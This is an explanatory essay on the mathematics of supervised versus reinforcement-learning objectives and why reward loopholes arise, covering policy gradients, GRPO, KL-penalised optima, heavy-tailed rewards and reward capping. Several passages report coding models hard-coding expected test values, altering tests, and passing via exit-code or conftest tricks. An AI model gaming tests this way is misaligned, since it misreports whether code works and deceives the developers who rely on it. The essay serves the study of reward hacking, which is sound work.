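# Why reinforcement learning has no equivalent of zero training loss, and what that means for reward loopholes

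## What do supervised learning and reinforcement learning each ask gradient descent to do?

A language model, like any neural network, gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs score better on some measure. Once a model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, developers usually train it further in two ways. Supervised learning gives the model examples of the output its designers want. Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own outputs and scores them. Many developers use one after the other. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the common recipe as a supervised stage that gives the model general knowledge of the task, followed by a reinforcement learning stage that improves a particular ability. Both stages use gradient descent, but they use it to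 improve different quantities.

### Parameters, losses and small steps

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, often many billions of them, and the symbol θ stands for the whole collection. A loss is a single number that measures how badly the model does on some data, so lower is better. Gradient descent reduces the loss in many small steps. At each step the training software works out the gradient, ∇L(θ), which records how fast the loss would change if each parameter moved by a tiny amount. It then moves all the parameters a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

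θ ← θ − α ∇L(θ)

The learning rate α sets the step length. If the aim is to raise a quantity instead of lowering it, the minus sign becomes a plus and the procedure is called gradient ascent.

The gradient shows only how small changes to the current parameters θ would affect the objective. A local optimum is a setting of θ that no small change can improve, and a global optimum is one that no other setting beats. Gradient descent on a neural network is not generally guaranteed to reach the global optimum, and a training run may exhaust its budget well before it reaches a local one. *Policy Gradient*, a set of unsigned teaching notes, states that the reinforcement learning methods described below often end at a local maximum. This is a rule of thumb, and it does not specify how much worse that maximum is than the global optimum.

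### The supervised objective

Supervised training starts from a fixed dataset D of pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is the output that the designers want for it. For a language model, x might be a programming problem and y a solution by an expert. The model assigns a probability to every possible output, and π_θ(y | x) denotes the probability it gives to y on input x. A model seen in this way, as a probability distribution over outputs given an input, is a policy. The usual supervised objective is

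minimise L(θ) = average over (x, y) in D of −log π_θ(y | x)

The quantity −log π is small when the model assigns the desired output a high probability and large when it assigns a low one. With natural logarithms, a desired output with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the average, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. An output with probability 1 would add nothing, though a whole dataset may not allow that for every output. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies this objective to a model that has already learned from a large corpus. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) writes the same loss as a sum over the dataset instead of an average, which changes its scale but not where its minimum lies.

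The dataset stays the same throughout. As θ changes, the model's predictions about the examples change, but the examples do not.

### The reinforcement learning objective

Reinforcement learning replaces the desired output with a score. The policy produces a complete output, or a whole sequence of actions in some environment. One such attempt is a rollout, written τ, and a reward function assigns it a number R(τ). The objective is the expected reward, the average over all the rollouts the current policy might produce, weighted by how likely it is to produce them:

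maximise J(θ) = E[R(τ)], with τ drawn from π_θ

Suppose a coding model's rollouts are programs, and unit tests supply the reward. Each test runs the program on a known input and compares the output with the expected one. The reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, so a policy that passes on a quarter of its attempts has an expected reward of 0.25. According to *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), the availability of such tests is a main reason reinforcement learning is popular for code generation, because they can be run automatically, at scale and with the same result each time.

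A test suite returns a verdict and no derivative, so there is nothing in it for gradient ascent to follow directly. The policy-gradient formula gets round this:

∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) ∇log π_θ(τ)]

∇log π_θ(τ) is the direction in parameter space that makes the rollout τ more likely. R(τ), the rollout's reward, scales that direction, and E averages the result over the policy's own rollouts. Training therefore pushes up the probability of each sampled rollout in proportion to its reward. Because probabilities must sum to one, rollouts with little or no reward become less likely.

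Expected reward is the sum of π_θ(τ) R(τ) over all rollouts τ. Only π_θ(τ) depends on the parameters θ, so the gradient is the sum of R(τ) ∇π_θ(τ). The rule for differentiating a logarithm gives ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting this puts the factor π_θ(τ) back in each term, so the sum is again an average over the policy's rollouts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models with reward, takes the derivation one step further. A rollout's probability is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The environment's responses do not depend on θ, so they drop out of the gradient, leaving a sum over the individual actions. For a language model, those actions are tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its output.

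Nobody can compute an average over every possible program, so training software estimates it from a finite batch of rollouts. The estimate is right on average but noisy. Stanford's course notes *Policy Gradients* explain that a rollout's score is a rough guide to the quality of each action in it, and that the same score may go to many actions that didn't affect the result. Once an update changes the policy, the old rollouts no longer represent it. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policy-gradient methods as needing a new batch after each update for this reason.

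Programmers often implement the policy gradient as a function they call a loss, but the name is misleading. *Part 3*, the policy-optimization chapter of OpenAI's Spinning Up course, explains that this function lacks both of the properties that make a supervised loss informative, because its data depend on the parameters and its value does not measure performance. For a given batch of rollouts, an optimiser can drive it to minus infinity while the policy gets much worse. Average reward is the useful measure of performance.

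### Baselines, PPO and GRPO

If every reward is positive, the plain formula pushes up the probability of every rollout in the batch, and learning depends on small differences between large pushes. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, typically an estimate of the policy's average reward for that input. The result, called the advantage, measures how much better or worse a rollout did than expected. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the input leaves the gradient unchanged on average and reduces its noise. According to *ExTra* (2026), a positive advantage reinforces a response, a negative one suppresses it, and one near zero produces little update.

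The simplest policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, applies the formula more or less as it stands, usually with a baseline. Two later algorithms account for much of the research on language models:

- **Proximal policy optimization (PPO)** takes several gradient steps on each batch of rollouts, but clips the objective so that a step gains nothing by moving an action's probability too far from where it stood when the batch was collected. It usually takes its baseline from a second network that learns to predict reward.
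- **Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)** drops the second network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the group-normalised advantage.

The clipping in PPO matters because a policy gradient, like any gradient, is reliable only for small steps. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) compared versions of the method on seven simulated robotics tasks. Scores were scaled so that a random policy received 0 and the best result received 1. Clipping at 20% averaged 0.82. With no clipping or other restraint, the average was −0.39, worse than random, because the policy collapsed on one of the tasks. PPO and GRPO also commonly use a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model, usually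 the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, used this penalty and sampled 64 outputs for each mathematics question.

Suppose that, during GRPO training, the coding model writes eight programs for one problem and two pass the tests. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all eight fail, the rewards are identical, the advantages are all zero by convention, and the problem contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

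### What the two kinds of data contain

Supervised data contain the desired output, whereas a reward only scores outputs that the model has already tried. If a model is rewarded for writing programs that pass tests, but none of its rollouts includes a correct program, the reward gives it no indication of what a correct program would look like.

*DeepSeekMath* describes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with one equation. In both, the update is a sum of ∇log π terms, one per token, each multiplied by a coefficient. Supervised fine-tuning draws its outputs from a fixed dataset and sets every coefficient to 1. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, draws its outputs from the current policy and derives the coefficients mainly from the reward.

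Jiang and colleagues go through a related piece of algebra, in which supervised fine-tuning becomes a special case of reinforcement learning. The "reward" is zero unless the model happens to reproduce the reference output exactly, and in that case it equals one divided by the probability of that output. The division is what matters. Suppose the policy gives a reference solution a probability of one in a million. A policy-gradient method with an ordinary reward would have to wait about a million rollouts to see it once. In the supervised version the factor of a million cancels the rarity, and the solution exerts its full pull the first time it comes up in the dataset. (How badly rarity slows reinforcement learning in practice depends on the policy and the reward.)

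Supervised learning and reinforcement learning are less distinct in practice than in their equations. Developers sometimes use rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which the model generates outputs, a filter keeps the correct ones, and supervised learning trains the model on those. Others mix expert demonstrations into reinforcement learning. For these hybrids, it is more useful to know where the outputs came from and who or what approved them than what the method is called.

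Reinforcement learning can reward a solution that no expert wrote down, which is much of its appeal, but it can also reward one that no expert would have accepted.

### Unit tests and loopholes

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the nth prime number, and the tests check that it returns 2 for n = 1, 11 for n = 5 and 29 for n = 10. One program computes primes. Another special-cases the tests, with three lines that return the right answers for those three inputs only. Both programs pass and receive a reward of 1. If they are the two successes in the group of eight above, GRPO gives each an advantage of +1.73.

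The proxy reward is the score that training uses, in this example the test result. The true reward is the score that would measure what the designers wanted, in this example whether the function works on every valid input. A loophole is a behaviour that earns high proxy reward, or low loss in supervised learning, without doing what the designers intended. Reward hacking is exploiting a loophole in a reward.

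Researchers define reward hacking differently. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) define it as poor performance on the true reward that results from optimising an imperfect proxy, which they describe as the first formal definition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes "poor" precise by requiring that the optimised policy earn less true reward than a base policy. Under that definition, a coding model that learns to solve many more problems honestly but also special-cases a few would not count as reward hacking, because its true reward has gone up overall.

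People who train and test coding models tend to apply the term to single outputs. In the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic (2025) used it for behaviour that "technically satisfies the rules of the task, but violates the intended purpose", such as hard-coding test values (quoted in Taucher, 2025). The coding rubric in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) likewise counts any way of passing the tests without solving the task. Applying the term to single outputs is more useful for questions about training, because policy gradients act on individual rollouts and an average over all tasks can hide a hack that is spreading.

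Special-casing has been observed in real models. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reported that the model occasionally returned the expected test values directly or altered the tests to match its code, typically after several failed attempts at a general solution. Test-based rewards have other loopholes too. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, a 2026 paper that trains open models with GRPO on difficult programming-contest problems, classifies some of its hacks as "exit-code" or "conftest" submissions. An exit code is the number a program returns to signal success or failure, and conftest is a configuration file that the testing tool loads before it runs the tests, so a model can use either to pass without solving the problem. A manual check of 400 submissions flagged by the paper's automatic criterion found that all of them were hacks. This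 is good evidence that the criterion raises few false alarms, but it gives no estimate of how many hacks the criterion missed.

### From the best score to the trained model

Some arguments about the risks of advanced AI rest on the assumption that training will produce the behaviour that scores highest under the training objective. For the coding model, that behaviour might be reliably fooling the tests on every problem, including those it cannot solve. Skalse and colleagues proved that, if every stochastic policy is allowed, some change of policy will raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one, unless one of the two rewards is constant. Their result shows that such policies exist, but not that a sequence of small steps, computed from the model's own attempts, leads to one. The strength of these arguments therefore depends on how close training comes to the highest-scoring behaviour,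 and on whether reinforcement learning comes closer than supervised learning.

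## Can supervised loss reach zero, and does expected reward have a ceiling?

To judge how close a training run is to the best possible score, we have to know what that score is. In supervised learning, the best possible loss is zero in some cases but not all. The loss, −log π, cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero only if the model gives every desired output a probability of 1. In reinforcement learning, the best possible score is known in some cases, but in others someone may always find a policy that scores higher.

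### Networks that fit random labels

The best-known evidence that neural networks can remove all their training errors comes from image classification. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one, so a picture of a frog might be labelled a truck. This left no pattern to learn, so a network could do well only by memorising the pictures. The training settings were the same as for the true labels.

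A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million parameters, matched the random label on 100% of the training images. The least successful network, which had a single hidden layer, matched 99.34%. On new images, both did about as well as guessing. Training took longer than it did on true labels, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with about a million pictures in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network matched 95.20% of the random labels without retuning. At least one network, AlexNet, did not converge on random labels when training also penalised large parameters.

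Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can represent any labelling of n examples, where d is the number of input values per example. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, and their experiments showed that gradient descent can find them, at least for image classifiers of that period.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) starts from the decade-old observation that the same networks reach low training error on both true and random labels, but do well on new images only when trained on true ones. Zero training error therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned what its designers wanted. If some of the labels are wrong, a network that reaches zero training error has learned the wrong labels too.

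### Zero error and zero loss

Training error counts wrong answers. An image is classified correctly when the right class has the highest probability, even if that probability is only 0.4. The cross-entropy loss (the average of −log π introduced above) keeps falling as that probability rises toward 1, but a network with an ordinary output layer cannot produce exactly 1.

Such a network gives each class a score z. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by dividing exp(z) for each class by the sum of exp(z) over all classes. Suppose there are ten classes and the right one leads each of the others by m. The loss on that example is

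ln(1 + 9 exp(−m))

This is about 0.059 for m = 5, 0.0004 for m = 10 and 0.00000002 for m = 20. It is above zero for every finite m. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, it can usually go on lowering the loss by scaling up its scores, which takes larger and larger parameters. The minimum lies at infinity. When Zhang and colleagues report that several networks converged to "zero loss", the loss was very small and not literally zero. (Some other losses, such as squared error, can reach exactly zero with finite parameters.)

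According to *Theory IIIb* (2018), linear networks trained by gradient descent on certain exponential losses still converge to the maximum-margin solution, which separates the classes by the widest gap. The paper argues that this extends to deep networks. Similarly, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) notes that a softmax policy attains the optimum, choosing the best action every time, only as its parameters go to infinity.

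Ambiguous data are a more serious obstacle, because they raise the floor itself. Suppose the same opening words appear many times in a corpus, followed half the time by one continuation and half the time by another. If the model gives the first continuation probability p and the second 1 − p, its average loss is

−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p)

The smallest value is at p = ½, where the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). Raising p improves the loss on half of the examples and worsens it by more on the other half. The general rule is

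cross-entropy = entropy of the data + KL(data ‖ model)

Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, given the input. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from those in the data, and it is never negative. A perfect model reduces the divergence to zero but does not change the entropy.

This floor did not apply to the random labels on CIFAR10 because each image kept one fixed label throughout training. It does apply to language-model pretraining, because short passages recur with different continuations and many contexts allow several reasonable next words. Developers also tend to train on a very large corpus only once or a few times, so most of the loss comes from text the model has had little chance to memorise. The loss therefore levels off above zero. The exact floor is unknown because nobody knows the exact entropy of human text.

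In supervised fine-tuning, a model may memorise a small dataset with one answer per prompt until its loss is close to zero, but its loss cannot get that low if the dataset gives several different answers to the same prompt.

### When expected reward has a ceiling

Many reinforcement learning problems do have a maximum. In a long-running environment the policy may receive a reward at every step, and designers commonly discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a little below 1. If no single reward exceeds r_max, the discounted total, called the return, is at most

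r_max (1 + γ + γ² + …) = r_max / (1 − γ)

Agarwal and colleagues give this bound for rewards between 0 and 1. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the return cannot exceed 100.

The best achievable return may be far below the bound. Suppose the environment offers its reward of 1 only on every tenth step, starting with the first. The best possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99^10), or about 10.5. A policy that earns 10 is close to perfect, although it earns only a tenth of the bound. Someone who did not know how often the reward was available could not tell from the score that the policy was close to perfect. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, a theorem by Bellman and Dreyfus guarantees that a best policy exists, but finding out what it earns generally means solving the problem.

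Pass/fail grading comes closest to a supervised loss. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, expected reward cannot exceed 1, and the failure rate cannot fall below zero. Reinforcement learning therefore does have an equivalent of zero loss in this setting, but reaching it may require exploiting loopholes. For example, if 5% of a set of programming problems have tests that contradict the problem statement, a model that does only what the statements ask cannot score above 0.95.

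Other rewards have no ceiling. If a game gives points each time a player hits a reappearing target, with no discount or time limit, a policy that circles the target forever collects an unlimited total. Learned reward models are a less obvious case. A reward model is a network trained on human judgements to predict how much people would like a response, and developers use its score as the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its last layer usually outputs a number with no built-in limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, point out that a model with a limited context can receive only finitely many texts, so one of them must have the highest score. They put the number of possible texts in their experiment at more than 10^2000, far too many to search for the highest-scoring one.

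### Rewards have no natural zero

Even where a maximum exists, the average reward during training does not show how far away it is. Suppose designers add a constant c to the reward of every rollout. The policy gradient becomes

E[(R(τ) + c) ∇log π_θ(τ)] = ∇J(θ) + c E[∇log π_θ(τ)]

The last expectation equals the sum of ∇π_θ(τ) over all rollouts, by the same rule for logarithms as before. The probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. The constant therefore drops out, just as a baseline does.

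Take the coding model that passes its tests on a quarter of its attempts. With rewards of 0 and 1 its expected reward is 0.25. With rewards of −1 and 0 it is −0.75, and with rewards of 99 and 100 it is 99.25. The three versions have the same policy gradient and the same best policy. Under GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean, the constant disappears from every batch and not only on average. (The constant has to apply to whole rollouts. Adding 1 at every step of a game with no fixed length would reward the policy for prolonging the game, which could change what the best policy is.)

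Adding a constant to a supervised loss also leaves its gradient unchanged, so this invariance alone does not distinguish supervised learning from reinforcement learning. Zero is meaningful in supervised learning because each term of the loss compares the model's prediction with an answer the designers supplied, and the term is zero only when the model is certain of that answer. An average reward of 99.25 involves no such comparison.

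The difference is that supervised learning supplies targets and, when the data are unambiguous, a known value for perfect performance. Reinforcement learning supplies no targets, and the best achievable reward is usually unknown. Pass/fail grading fixes the maximum reward at 1 but still doesn't show what would earn it. This matters for loopholes because at most levels of reward an undiscovered behaviour could score higher, whereas nothing could improve on a supervised loss of zero on the training data.

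### What a KL penalty does to the optimum

Designers can change the objective so that its optimum is finite and has a known form. The usual method is a KL penalty of strength β:

maximise E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is an output, r(y) is its reward and π_ref is the reference model. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over outputs that the policy π produces.

The derivation takes a few lines. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) sets it out by combining the two terms into one sum over outputs:

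−β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The products π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1, so call their total Z and divide by it. This defines a new policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting π* into the sum turns the whole objective into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π* and the best value of the objective is β log Z. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same policy using Lagrange multipliers. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to control theory in the 2000s and argues that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

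The optimum multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so they sum to 1. If a loophole's reward is Δ higher than that of every other output, its odds rise by a factor of exp(Δ/β). Suppose the reference model produces the loophole once in 10,000 outputs and Δ = 1.

| Penalty strength β | Factor exp(1/β) | Probability of the loophole at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
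| 0.05 | 490 million | 0.99998 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.0007 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0003 |

As β falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the loophole abruptly goes from rare to most of the optimal policy's output. It reaches half of the output when β equals Δ divided by the logarithm of the odds against the loophole, which here is about 0.11. To use this formula to set β safely, a designer would need to know the loophole's reward and probability in advance.

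In practice β can be much smaller. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used 0.005 in the main experiments of *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. At that value, a lead of one point multiplies the odds by about 10^87. Reward models differ in scale, so one point on one model may mean little on another, but a penalty this weak rules out very few loopholes at the optimum. Training may never reach that optimum, since a behaviour that the policy never samples earns no reward.

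The formula is also not enough to find the best score in practice. Z is a sum over every possible output, and in the example with β = 0.1 it is about 3.2 times what it would be if the loophole had no reward advantage. Someone estimating Z from 1,000 samples of the reference model would have about a 90% chance of seeing no loophole, and would then conclude that the policy was already optimal. The KL penalty gives a finite optimum, but finding it requires knowing about the same rare behaviours that were missing before.

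The penalty also restrains good behaviour that is rare. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give the example of a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning response at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With β = 1, the optimal policy still gives the left-leaning response 77% of the time. If the designers exaggerate the user's preference by setting the rewards to 0 and 3, the neutral share rises to 69%, and the user's average benefit rises from 1.23 to 1.69. Exaggerating rewards would also make the policy use a high-reward loophole more often.

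Under pass/fail grading, a loophole that passes gets the same reward as an honest solution that passes. Suppose the reference model solves a problem honestly 20% of the time and special-cases the tests 1% of the time. The optimal policy scales both probabilities by the same factor, exp(r/β), so the ratio of honest solutions to loopholes stays at 20 to 1 for any β. On a problem the model can hardly ever solve honestly, nearly all the passing outputs are loopholes, so with a small β, nearly all of the optimal policy's outputs are loopholes too.

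This assumes that the network can represent π* exactly. For a small β, the ideal policy is the reference model with its failing outputs removed and the relative frequencies of its passing outputs unchanged. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the qualitative prediction that if the network cannot represent that policy, training will tend towards policies that repeat a few passing outputs. If this is right, the 20 to 1 ratio is no protection, because a pass/fail reward does not ensure that those few outputs are honest.

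### Rewards with heavy tails

The formula for π* makes sense only if Z is finite, a condition that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states. Z is always finite if rewards have a maximum. Otherwise, whether Z is finite depends on how quickly rewards become rare as they get larger.

Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every t > 0. They prove that if the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any reward target and any positive KL limit, however small, some policy has an average reward above the target and a KL divergence from the reference model below the limit. In that case Z is infinite for every β, and the penalised objective has no maximum.

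The proof constructs policies that make extreme rewards slightly more common. Suppose the reference model's reward has a heavy tail, exceeding x with probability 1/x³. A new policy produces rewards above 1,000 on 1% of its outputs instead of one in a billion, and otherwise behaves as before. This adds at least about 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. Another policy produces rewards above one million on one output in 100,000. It also gains at least about 10, but its divergence is only 0.0003. Raising the threshold further gives the same gain with even less divergence. If the tail were exponential instead, with probability exp(−x), both policies would have a divergence of about 10, so raising the threshold would not reduce it.

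Such a policy is nearly identical to the reference model, so its true reward is also nearly the same, unless the rare extreme outputs are very good. If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward model, the proxy reward can grow without limit while the true reward does not improve. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They stress that many other kinds of policy also score well, and that which one training produces depends on the training dynamics.

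Their results for light-tailed errors are more encouraging. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the optimal policy's true reward without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and they say it seems to fail in practice. They give a counterexample in which the error averages zero at every level of true reward but is large only for outputs with middling true reward. Selecting for very high proxy reward then favors middling outputs with large positive errors, and in the limit the true reward is no better than average.

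Kwa and colleagues also checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, which had 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then ran an automated search for high-scoring sequences. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have raised average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. This is reasonable evidence that those two reward models were safe from this failure, but the tests covered only a tiny part of the space of possible texts. They are also weak evidence about other kinds of reward, such as trading profits, which are known to be heavy-tailed.

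In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL with the Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes outputs whose probability has risen by a large factor. They prove that, for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence also limits how far the average reward can rise. In the example with the 1/x³ tail, the Rényi divergence of order 2 would be about 11.5 for the policy with rewards above 1,000 and 18.4 for the one with rewards above one million, so the penalty grows as the policy moves further into the tail, whereas the KL penalty shrinks.

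They tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO against a small reward model, using a stronger one in place of the true reward. Ordinary reward-model scores looked light-tailed, so they made the tails heavy by raising scores to powers as high as 10. The relation between proxy and true reward became erratic under the KL penalty and was smoother under higher-order Rényi penalties. The test shows that the mechanism works when tails are heavy, but not how often they are. The theorem limits only the proxy reward, so a policy can still exploit a loophole within the budget.

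### Capping the reward

A simpler way to rule out runaway scores is to bound the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and B, Z is finite and at least 1, so the optimal policy cannot make any output more than exp(B/β) times as likely as the reference model does. Wang and colleagues prove a related limit: the KL divergence of the optimal policy grows at most in proportion to B/β. Both limits depend on the ratio of B to β, so they can be loose even when B is small. With B = 1 and β = 0.005, the permitted factor is again about 10^87.

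Bounding a reward also discards information. A hard cap gives every output above it the same score, so the optimal policy ranks those outputs by how common they already were. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping the profits of a stock-trading system would remove its incentive to take account of very large gains and losses. Wang and colleagues argue that the shape of the reward below the cap matters as much as the cap. They prove that, when the designers know the user's true preferences, the best bounded reward gives the maximum to every response whose benefit is above a threshold, which is the average benefit of the resulting policy, and 0 to every response below it. If the designers' estimate of those preferences is wrong and places a loophole above the threshold, the loophole gets the maximum reward.

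Fu and colleagues use a smooth bound. Their method, Preference as Reward, compares the response with one from the reference model:

reward = sigmoid(r − r_ref)

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It is steepest at zero, which is where training begins if the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, and it flattens as the score rises. An extra point of reward-model score therefore raises the sigmoid's output a lot early in training and very little later.

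They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and had another language model compare its answers with those of the supervised model it started from. After one pass through the data, the model trained on raw scores won 0.1% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, adjusted for length. The model trained with the sigmoid won 70.8%, and the one trained on rewards rescaled by their running minimum and maximum won 67.0%. The model trained on rewards clipped to within one standard deviation of a running average won none. The clipping limits could rise along with the scores, which may be why clipping gave so little protection.

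Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit of bounding the reward to PPO's critic, a reward-predicting network that learns poorly when rewards are very large. Their results therefore do not show that the bound worked by changing the optimum. The benefit was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic, and less evident on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that was stable without shaping. The best checkpoint of a run improved little, but training could continue for longer before the answers got worse.

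Caps can also apply to parts of a rollout. Some developers score each step of a model's reasoning and add up the scores, so a model can earn more by writing more steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes two remedies: capping the reward for each step, and limiting how much it may change from one step to the next. Both complicate the reward, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that the policy can exploit each new component of a shaped reward.

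With a sigmoid reward, the top of the scale at least has a fixed meaning. An average close to 1 means that the reward model scores nearly all the policy's responses far above the reference responses. A policy that reliably exploited errors in the reward model would have the same average.

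## Why is rare high-reward behaviour hard for policy gradients to find?

How much a behaviour affects a policy-gradient update depends on how often the policy produces it, so a high-reward behaviour that almost never occurs has almost no influence on training, whether it is a legitimate solution or a loophole. We can calculate the size of this effect by hand for a problem with only two possible answers.

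### A problem with two answers

A model must choose between answer A, which earns a reward of 1, and answer B, which earns 0. It has one adjustable score, or logit, for each answer, z_A and z_B, and a softmax gives A the probability

p = exp(z_A) / (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B))

Only the gap z_A − z_B matters, and p changes at a rate of p(1 − p) as the gap grows.

The expected reward is p. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the gradient for any one-step problem of this kind. The derivative with respect to an action's logit is the action's probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward. For A this is p(1 − p), and for B it is −p(1 − p). If the steps are small enough to treat training as continuous in time, the gap grows at a rate of 2p(1 − p), so

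dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²

Supervised learning with A as the label minimises −ln p. It raises z_A at a rate of 1 − p and lowers z_B at the same rate, so

dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)²

The policy gradient has one extra factor of p. Integrating the two equations from a starting probability p₀ gives the time each method takes to reach p = ½:

policy gradient: ½[1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀)] + ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)

supervised: ½[2 − 1/(1 − p₀) + ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)]

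For small p₀, these are roughly 1/(2p₀) and ½ ln(1/p₀). Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.1, one unit of time is ten steps.

| Starting probability of the better answer | Policy gradient, time to ½ | Supervised learning, time to ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 54 | 2.8 |
| 0.001 | 506 | 4.0 |
| 0.000001 | 500,000 | 7.4 |

The policy gradient spends most of this time on a plateau. It takes half of the 506 units to raise the probability of the better answer from 0.001 to 0.002, and only the last seven to raise it from 0.1 to 0.5. A flat reward curve is therefore weak evidence that the policy has nothing better to find. Once the better answer is common, the policy gradient is about as fast as supervised learning, taking 54 units to go from 0.5 to 0.99 compared with 51.

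If A's reward exceeds B's by Δ instead of 1, the time policy gradient takes to learn A is divided by Δ. When A is rare, this time is about 1/(2Δp₀), where p₀ is A's initial probability. Making A ten times as common initially therefore shortens learning as much as making the reward gap ten times as large.

### Supervised learning on the model's own successes

The extra factor of p appears in any problem with pass/fail rewards. Let p now stand for the policy's total probability of passing on a given prompt, summed over all passing outputs. Failures have a reward of 0 and drop out of the policy gradient, and successes make up a fraction p of the rollouts, so

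∇p = E[R ∇log π] = p × E[∇log π | success]

The average on the right is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successes. The policy gradient is that gradient multiplied by the success rate, p. Davis and Recht (2025) derive this in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, and *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates it by showing that multiplying the policy gradient by 1/p gives the gradient of log p.

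The same identity gives the two methods' relative speed for any network trained on a single prompt. The policy gradient follows ∇p, which raises the success rate p at a rate of |∇p|². Following ∇log p raises it at |∇p|²/p, so at the same parameters the policy gradient does so exactly p times as fast.

When a model trains on many prompts, methods differ in how much weight they give each one. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) expresses several methods as weights on ∇p, where p is the model's success rate on a prompt. Plain policy gradients use a weight of 1, GRPO uses 1/√(p(1 − p)), and maximum likelihood, the supervised objective, uses 1/p. For a prompt with a success rate of 0.001, these weights are 1, about 32 and 1,000. In the two-answer problem, GRPO's weight shortens the time to reach a success rate of one half to about 32 units from a start of 0.001, and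 to about 1,000 from one in a million. These figures assume that the software uses the exact value of p. GRPO's weight also rises as p approaches 1, so it emphasises prompts that the model nearly always solves as well as those it nearly always fails.

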